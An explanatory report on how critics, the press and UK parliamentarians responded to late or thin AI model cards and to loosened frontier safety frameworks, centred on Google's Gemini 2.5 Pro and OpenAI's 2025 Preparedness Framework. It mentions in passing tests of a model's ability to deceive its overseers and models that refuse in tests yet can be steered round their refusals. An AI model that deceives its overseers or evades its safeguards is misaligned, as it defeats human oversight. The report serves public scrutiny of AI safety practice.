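# How press, public and politicians responded to weakened or late AI safety documents, 2024–2025

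## What the companies had promised, and when they fell short

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish two main kinds of safety document. A model card, which some companies call a system card, accompanies one model and describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. A safety framework covers all of a company's most capable models and sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In 2023 and 2024 the leading developers promised several governments that they would publish such documents. The promises were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them. During 2024 and 2025 some of the same companies published model cards weeks or months after the models, released models without a card, missed a deadline for safety frameworks, or rewrote their existing frameworks. Reporters and campaigners accused them of breaking their word,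 and in August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed a public letter to Google on the subject.

### What the documents are for

Google was one of the first companies to propose model cards, in 2019, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). A card for a large model now usually contains performance figures, known weaknesses and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers, outside experts and policymakers use the cards to judge how dangerous a model is, as Fortune (2025) explained when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without one. A few customers read them too, including Manton Reece (2025), a software developer who pays for OpenAI's services. He wrote on his blog that a missing card was "a little concerning" but that he did not want to overreact.

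Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without added protections. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards must be in place during development. Eight of the twelve frameworks also state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

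GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, shows how the two documents work together. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came with a scorecard that rated the model's risk on a scale from low to critical. The ratings appeared beside the rule from OpenAI's framework at the time: the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those at "high" or below. The framework therefore determines what the company must do about the score in the card. If the card is late, people are using the model before anyone outside the company can check its score. If the company loosens the framework, the same score may lead to a weaker precaution.

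A company that has not published a card may still have run safety tests, but the missing card makes this harder for outsiders to verify. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks on the internet, more than three weeks before it published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), in which it stated that it had tested the tool before launch. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in March 2025, the newsletter Transformer complained that outsiders had no way to know whether Google had run any safety evaluations.

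### The three sets of promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the earliest of these promises on 21 July 2023, when they agreed to eight commitments drawn up with the Biden administration (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth commitment, the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the model's safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as the company could responsibly disclose them, its significant limitations, its effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

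In the July text, "within scope" covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose new model trails a rival's does not have to publish a report. Eight more companies signed in September 2023. For that announcement, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model each company had itself produced, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Neither version includes a method for deciding when a model is more powerful "overall". For example, OpenAI described GPT-4o as equal to its earlier GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code but much better in other languages, which leaves it unclear whether GPT-4o counts as more powerful overall.

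The text is no clearer about timing. Its preamble mentions a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and, in the same passage, publishing the results of the assessments. The sixth commitment has no deadline. The text also does not define "public release", so it is unclear whether the term covers a trial version, or a product like Deep Research, which OpenAI at first sold only to Pro subscribers.

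Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance with all eight commitments by scoring sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. A zero on an indicator could mean that a company had acted but not disclosed it, because only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything about their own conduct. The White House had also set up no mechanism to monitor the companies.

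On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI (CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*). The third action in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is to publish transparency reports "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". This covers more models than the White House text, because a model doesn't have to outperform the whole industry to count. But the wording is softer. Developers "should" publish, in line with a "risk-based approach", and the G7 governments called the code a "living document" that they would revise. They wanted developers to test systems "in particular before deployment and placement on the market", which implies that these are two different events, but they defined neither. They also asked developers to keep the reports up to date, but set no deadline for the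 first one.

The Seoul commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as xAI, which had not joined the White House list. MLex (2025) reported four additions on 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This is the only promise in the three documents that has a deadline.

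Two numbered paragraphs became important in the later disputes. In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout their life, "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing those risks. This second promise is easy to keep, because "if at all" lets a company that used no outside testers comply by saying so, but a company that gives no answer breaks it.

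The signatories also said their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to publish any updates, "including their reasons". Rewriting a framework, even to weaken it, is therefore not in itself a breach if the company publicly explains the change. Paragraph IV commits them more firmly not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds.

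The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not deployment. Paragraph I covers assessment but not publication. Paragraph VII requires public transparency but sets no date, and it exempts information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. A company that tests a model before release and publishes the results two months later can therefore argue that it has kept to the letter of the commitments. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google evidently saw this gap. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google's AI division, they asked Google to treat a publicly accessible model as deployed and to publish a timeline for future safety reports.

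### Late, thin, missing and rewritten

The complaints of 2024 and 2025 concern four different failings, and the promises bear on each of them differently.

A late document is one that appears after people can already use the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o came nearly three months after the model. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro took 22 days. Google said this was because the first version was an "experimental" release. Calling these cards late assumes that a report is due on the day of release. None of the three texts sets that deadline, though it is a natural reading of a promise to report on new releases.

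A thin document has been published but leaves out much of what a reader would want. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an expert on AI governance who called Google's first card, which was six pages long, "meager". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the card for Meta's Llama 4 was about as brief. The White House text lists the topics a report should cover, so a reader can check whether one is missing, but how much detail is enough remains a matter of judgement.

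Sometimes companies published no document at all. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card and told TechCrunch, in a statement reproduced by AllSides (2025), that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That defence relies on the scope clauses, but they don't excuse a company that signed at Seoul and never published a framework. METR counted six such companies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of papers. xAI's framework was late. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and the finished framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025.

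A revised safety document can be complete and on time but still draw criticism for promising less than the previous version. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a new passage about what OpenAI might do if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. Whether such revisions meet the Seoul commitments depends on whether the company gave its reasons, while critics mostly care whether the new terms are weaker. Companies continued to revise their documents after 2025. In July 2026 the reviewers behind the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies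 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The table lists the episodes in date order. Delays for model cards run from the model's release date, and delays for frameworks run from 10 February 2025.

| Date | Company | Document | Promise concerned | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o system card | White House | Nearly three months (8 August 2024) | OpenAI |
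| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI | Deep Research system card | White House; Seoul | 23 days (25 February 2025) | OpenAI |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI | Finished safety framework | Seoul, framework deadline | 191 days (20 August 2025) | xAI |
| 10 February 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Safety framework | Seoul, framework deadline | None published by December 2025 | METR |
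| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | White House; G7; Seoul, paragraphs I and VIII | 22 days (16 April 2025) | PauseAI |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 model card | White House; Seoul | No delay; thin | Nolan |
| 14 April 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.1 system card | White House, if in scope | No card; OpenAI planned none | AllSides |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Seoul, clause on changes | No delay; rewritten | Fortune |
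| May 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Seoul, clause on changes | No delay; rewritten | METR |
| July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 system card | Seoul | No card by 17 July 2025 | Fortune |
| 29 August 2025 | Google | Account of who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro (parliamentarians' letter) | Seoul, paragraph VIII | Letter sent 157 days after release | PauseAI UK |

### Three views of the episodes

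Critics hold that the companies broke their promises and that publicity should make them keep the next ones. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called the failures "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered for the duty. The companies' defenders reply that the documents came at the proper time or changed for good reasons. Google DeepMind maintained in August 2025 that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. Sceptics agree that the companies fell short, but doubt that publicity can enforce a promise when there is no penalty for breaking it. One writer can hold more than one of these views. Transformer, for example, described transparency as the only means of enforcing good practice under self-regulation,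 and concluded in the same article that governments would have to regulate.

These views differ on four questions of fact. The first is how much coverage the episodes received and who noticed it, because people cannot press companies over something they have not heard about. The second is whether customers left or investors sold, which would have given the companies a commercial reason to keep their word. The third is whether the companies changed their conduct afterwards because of the criticism rather than for reasons of their own, which critics need some evidence to show. The fourth is whether lawmakers acted. If they did, critics can argue that the publicity prompted them, though sceptics can reply that publicity was not enough without a law.

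## The critics' case: Google broke a public promise

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the critics' best-documented case. Google had accepted all three sets of promises and advertised the model as better than its rivals, but it published no safety results on the day of release. It gave several explanations over the next five months, and readers can check some of them against documents Google published later.

### From the release to the technical report

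Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". Transformer pointed out that week that the announcement did not contain the word "safety", and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It was particularly worried about biological weapons, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models, and without a model card nobody outside Google could tell whether it was also more dangerous.

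On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the model was an "experimental" release. According to TIME's later account of Doshi's reasoning, Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, improves it using feedback, and publishes a card when the finished product launches. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests. But TIME noted that only days before the interview, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had written on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

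Google had still not published a card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn reported the story for Fortune. They had also asked whether Google had given the model to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, or to its American counterpart. Google did not answer this in its statement, although it had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Wachter thought companies were under more pressure than before to be first. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology also thought the companies were releasing models too quickly. Bankston said that if they kept failing to report on those models, lawmakers would have to set transparency requirements "that the companies can't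 shirk".

Google published its first card a week later, on 16 April, when it was calling the model a "Preview". Much of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) concerns performance. The numerical safety results fit in one five-row table of changes relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In automated tests, for example, the new model's text answers broke Google's safety rules 3.6 percentage points less often, but the table does not show how often either model broke them. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework in one line, without results. It mentioned no outside testers, and it promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon".

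Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also objected to how little the card contained. Gülen (2025) names both in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, and their arguments appear in the Polish edition, Dataconomy's *Eksperci twierdzą, że raport bezpieczeństwa Gemini 2.5 jest zbyt cienki* (2025). Wildeford said that such a sparse report, weeks after the launch, made it impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its safety commitments. Woodside doubted that Google was committed to timely reporting. Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. The article also contains a complaint that the card omits the safety framework, but this is not quite right, since the framework does appear in that one line.

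Bankston called the card evidence of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" and offered two explanations for its gaps, which Kahn and Nolan reported on 17 April. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by the time it published the card. Or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and said it would publish one full technical report for each family of models, when the final version was ready. Bankston also worried about this plan, because a version Google had retrained for a particular purpose, such as cybersecurity, might behave very differently from the model in the report.

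Google added the missing results on 28 April, in a card that had grown to 17 pages. The tests covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and a model's ability to deceive the people overseeing it. For each area, the framework sets "critical capability levels", Google's version of capability thresholds, and lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in its 9 May version, shows that the March model reached no critical level but did reach the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. It was preparing to test more often and speeding up work on its protections.

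The card gives no dates for these tests, so Bankston's first explanation remains possible, but one passage suggests another. Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, "gave us confidence" that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under the framework, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. Google may therefore have thought that the older model's results were enough to justify the release, and tested the new model on its own schedule. Gemini 2.5 did stay below the critical level, but hundreds of millions of people already had access to it when Google disclosed that the model's hacking skills had set off an early warning.

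In June Google published the promised technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, which describes the outside testing in about three pages. Google paid a small number of independent groups, including civil society organisations and companies, to test the model for several weeks using their own methods. One group asked experts to pose as attackers planning a chemical or biological attack. They found the model's information often accurate but its instructions too general to help an attacker. Google did not name the groups, but it said they had mainly tested "Preview 05-06", a version released in May, about six weeks after the public first got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The groups did not test the final version.

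### The protest and the letter

On 30 June, supporters of PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a moratorium on the development of the most advanced AI, demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London. The group had announced the event in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* as its biggest protest to date, with more than 100 people expected. In *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the organisers' immediate request was only that Google honour the promises it had already made. They accepted that existing models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that if companies could ignore their commitments while the risks were low, there was little hope of holding them to account once the risks were high.

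The press did not necessarily pick up this narrow message. Loubser's report for the local Islington Tribune, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, said the protesters staged a mock trial on the company's doorstep. It opened with their call for a pause and their warning that AI could wipe everybody out. The first protester in the article had flown in from Philadelphia and spoke about the death of "you and your kids".

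Two months later the group's British branch found a more prominent set of messengers. Volunteers emailed their MPs and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which PauseAI UK published on 29 August after giving TIME an exclusive preview. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They were especially troubled that Google had helped to establish the Seoul standards and was now among the first to abandon them. They repeated the three demands of the June protest:

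1. Google should define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use.
2. It should publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent organisations that tested the model and give the exact timing of their tests.

Nolan and TIME both reported 60 signatories, while the letter's page lists 63. Of those 63, 14 sat in the House of Commons and 22 in the House of Lords, including the bishops of Leeds and Oxford. Ten were members of the Scottish Parliament, ten of the Northern Ireland Assembly and seven of the Welsh Parliament. These 27 members of the devolved legislatures could not question the ministers in London who are responsible for UK AISI. The 14 MPs made up about 2% of the Commons. They included all four Green MPs and all four Plaid Cymru MPs, but only three from the governing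 Labour Party. The letter had wide support across parties and nations, but little in the Commons, which matters most for legislation.

Some of the signatories were well known. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" to deploy powerful systems without safeguards if companies treated their commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, said voluntary promises work only if they are transparent. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, made much the same comparison as Wachter, asking TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker that released a vehicle and invited drivers to report when the brakes failed.

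Google DeepMind denied any breach and said that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that UK AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, information that Fortune had not received in April. But Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

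Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but that it was also worried about other companies' conduct. Miller wanted "real regulation" to replace the pledges. In the letter's background document, PauseAI said it wanted to hold Google to account to preserve the legitimacy of the international AI summits and to make it easier to pass future laws.

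### Did Google break its commitments?

The "experimental" label is Google's weakest defence. Anyone can use the model free of charge, which makes it hard to argue that this was a limited trial and not a "public release" under the White House text. The documents also undermine Doshi's account, in which Google uses an experimental release to gather feedback, improves the model and then publishes a card for the finished product. The benchmark scores in the April card come from the March model, and Google explained in a footnote to the May version that the model it had been calling "Preview" was the "Experimental" model of 25 March. Google had therefore only renamed the model in the three weeks before it published the first card.

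The White House commitments apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro only if it was ahead of the industry frontier, and Google's own figures on that were mixed. In the April card, the model leads on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 18.8% against 14.0% for its best rival. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, it trails Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 63.8% against 70.3%. Still, Google had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it would have struggled to argue later that the model was not ahead.

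If the commitments applied, the first card did not satisfy them. Google left out three topics that the text lists, namely dangerous capabilities, risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April and covered the other two topics in June. By the summer it had published roughly what it promised in 2023, so the remaining complaint is that this took about three months.

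After the letter appeared, people argued publicly about whether lateness alone breaks a promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that Google had not necessarily broken its promise, because neither the Seoul nor the White House text required it to publish on the day of release. Supporters of the letter replied that a promise to inform the public implies doing so in time to be useful, which people naturally take to mean by the time of release. They added that Google could have written a two-month delay into the commitment if it had wanted one. This is a reasonable account of how people understand promises, but it shows only that Google broke the spirit of the text, not its wording. PauseAI's background document makes a similar distinction. It accuses Google of violating only "the spirit" of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment,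 but of "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII.

Before the letter, Google had partly kept paragraph VIII, its promise to explain what role outsiders play in assessing risks. Its account of the outside groups, which describes their payment, access and methods, also appears in the July version of the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The signatories mentioned only the "minimal" model card, not the technical report. They also asked for the outsiders' names and the dates of their tests, which the paragraph, in AGORA's copy, does not require.

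The charge does hold for governments, though. Paragraph VIII mentions them expressly, Fortune asked Google about them directly, and Google didn't answer for almost five months. The technical report may even have misled people. Google wrote that its testers "included civil society and commercial organizations", and a reader could easily have concluded that no government had tested the model. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, so Google could say that it eventually complied by answering TIME. But by then TIME was about to publish the accusation, and Google could have settled the matter with one sentence months earlier. Nolan's headline about the "delayed" safety report emphasized lateness, where the text supports the critics less.

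Paragraph I is harder to judge. Google says it tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. Google promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. Defenders of the letter thought Google's admission about UK AISI was worse than anything in the letter, because an institute that receives models only after release loses much of its purpose. They also thought it very likely that no other outsider had seen the model before release. The outside groups in the technical report focused on a version from May, which is consistent with that guess but does not prove it.

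After reading the letter's supporting material, Stein-Perlman conceded that Google had, on balance, not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but added that perhaps he did not care much about those particular commitments. He thought public release was a poor time to demand information, partly because he believed that most of the risk arises earlier, when companies use new models internally. The letter's defenders replied that Google had made a promise about public releases and none about internal use. They said that if nobody objected when Google broke that promise, other companies would learn that they could ignore theirs.

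Stein-Perlman also thought Google was an odd target. He ranked it third at worst among the companies for publishing test results, far ahead of Meta and xAI. When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. The letter's supporters replied that people already expected little of Meta and xAI, whereas few knew that Google had fallen short. One supporter added that Google's lead in the technology made its conduct matter more. The campaign may have been selective, but that doesn't affect whether Google kept its own promise.

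His last objection was that if companies had to publish on the day of release, they might rush their tests, and safety staff might have to put paperwork ahead of more important work. He preferred a deadline of one month after release. Google's first card, published after 22 days, would have met that deadline, and the results on dangerous capabilities, published after 34 days, would have been slightly late. His proposal is compatible with the letter's second demand, because the signatories asked Google to publish a timeline without specifying how long it should be.

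## The defence: safety documents are meant to change

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was mostly about timing. Critics also faulted OpenAI and Anthropic for rewriting their safety frameworks, and the companies' defenders have more to say about that criticism. They argue that the frameworks are early attempts at a new practice, that companies publish them voluntarily, and that companies will promise less next time if critics treat every revision as a betrayal.

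### The case for revision

In its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI called the text a "living document", described its own risk levels as speculative and said it expected to refine them. Some readers took this as a good sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was "very happy" that it was open to revision, because he found it vague and thought some of its danger thresholds were too high. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader hoped for lower thresholds in the finished version. But both wanted stricter rules, so they were not endorsing a revision that loosened them.

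No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to have a framework in 2023. A company that publishes a detailed one may attract more criticism than the six Seoul signatories that still had none in December 2025, because critics can compare its text with the next version.

Holden Karnofsky has set out the defence at greatest length. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and led the work on the third version of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his personal views, he wrote that he had always thought of the original as a "v1". He was frustrated that people treated it as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. He said he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected this. This is direct evidence that punishing revisions can lead companies to promise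 less, although it comes from someone defending his own revision.

Karnofsky argues more broadly that nobody can predict AI well enough to write good rules years ahead. A rule that turns out to be wrong can tie up a company's safety staff in work of little value. It can also lead people to follow its letter and ignore its purpose, or turn colleagues against safety work in general. He wants outsiders to judge each change on its merits, without ignoring it or presuming that it is bad.

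The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their reasons for any update, so a defensible revision should have reasons that are both good and public.

### OpenAI's framework, before and after

OpenAI replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most to the dispute.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
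| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | A score of "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning mentioned only for models whose weights OpenAI will release |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Independent tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible |
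| Rival with weaker safeguards | No provision | Possible change to OpenAI's safeguards, on four conditions |

Persuasion attracted the most attention. In 2023 OpenAI had worried that a highly persuasive model could "dramatically affect elections". In its first worked example, a new model reaches the high level for persuasion, and OpenAI holds it back until safeguards reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not say which it failed. It would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse.

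Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the narrower focus in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). She said the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". An outside researcher, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also thought the change reasonable, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon. Persuasion can also do good, and Goldman and Kahn cited research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

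Other experts were unconvinced. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that combats AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states.

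Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found it useful that OpenAI shared its thinking, but she was concerned that companies might drop a risk just as their models approached it. Her concern has some basis, because Axios reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. The old framework would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model rated one level higher without further safeguards. OpenAI may have been right that persuasion needs different controls, but misuse can be investigated only after release, so the change also removed a check that might soon have delayed a product.

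OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is only partly true. No precaution started at "medium", and the boundary between medium and high remains the threshold for "High". But in 2023 OpenAI also planned to repeat its capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place, and to release it only if it then scored "medium" or lower.

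In 2025 OpenAI called that method flawed, with some justification. A protected model may refuse every question in a test and still help an attacker who finds a way round the refusals. The company now writes a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the report, and the company's leadership makes the decision. This process is more thorough, but outsiders can no longer compare a score with a published limit.

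They may not see the report either. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI would publish its Safeguards Reports with each new model. In the framework, OpenAI promised only to release "information about safeguards" for models beyond the High threshold, and it could summarise or redact that information.

The rule on fine-tuning is harder to defend. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and an attacker could use it to bring out dangerous abilities. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for misuse. In 2025 it promised to test a version that almost never refuses requests, but mentioned fine-tuning only as an example for models whose weights it would release. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it. OpenAI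 added in a footnote that a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold will "ordinarily" need no further safety measures, unless the company has reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His complaint, as Goldman and Kahn summarised it, was that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. That is broadly right, though OpenAI may still have to reassess a model if it lets customers fine-tune it themselves. Adler was also right that OpenAI made the change quietly. OpenAI listed twelve key changes at the end of the framework without mentioning the narrower rule, and in the closest entry it described the new wording as "more detail" on testing methods.

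OpenAI also left a change to its audit rules out of its list of changes. In the old framework, it promised that independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards, at intervals of its choosing. Under the new one, OpenAI decides whether a model warrants outside testing at all. None of the critics in Goldman and Kahn's article raised this change. On both points, OpenAI published the new rule but didn't explain why it had weakened the old one, as the Seoul commitments required. Adler still said he was happy overall to see an update, which he said was probably a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

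### The clause about rivals

The most contentious addition deals with a rival that develops or releases a system of High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI might then change the safeguards it requires of itself, subject to four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
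3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

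Readers of Fortune could not easily judge whether this was fair. Goldman and Kahn quoted OpenAI's sentence about adjusting its requirements but left out the next sentence of *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains all four conditions. They also wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems, but it allows only a different level of safeguards, and only if the rival's safeguards are worse. Elsewhere in the framework OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out adequate protections.

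Their account of the old policy was also incomplete. They wrote that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". That limit applied to the score after safeguards, so even in 2023 OpenAI could have released a model that scored "high" without safeguards if adding them brought the score down to medium. The two versions of the policy are closer on this point than the article suggests. Axios did not mention the clause about rivals, and The Decoder gave only the condition about overall risk.

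METR had already suggested an exception like OpenAI's in 2023, when it first proposed such policies. Williams and Freund trace the history of Anthropic's version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Its second, from October 2024, allowed this if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's clause is narrower in one respect, because it does not cover a rival that is only about to reach a threshold.

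The clause's weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Its leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or act without it, although the board can reverse the decision. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to satisfy. Once one dangerous system is available, a company can argue that a second adds little risk. If several developers reason this way, the others will lower their standards to slightly above those of the least careful one.

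### OpenAI's late and missing cards

The argument for revising safety documents does not apply to late model cards. A new version may improve a framework, but delaying a model card helps readers only if the company uses the time to test more thoroughly.

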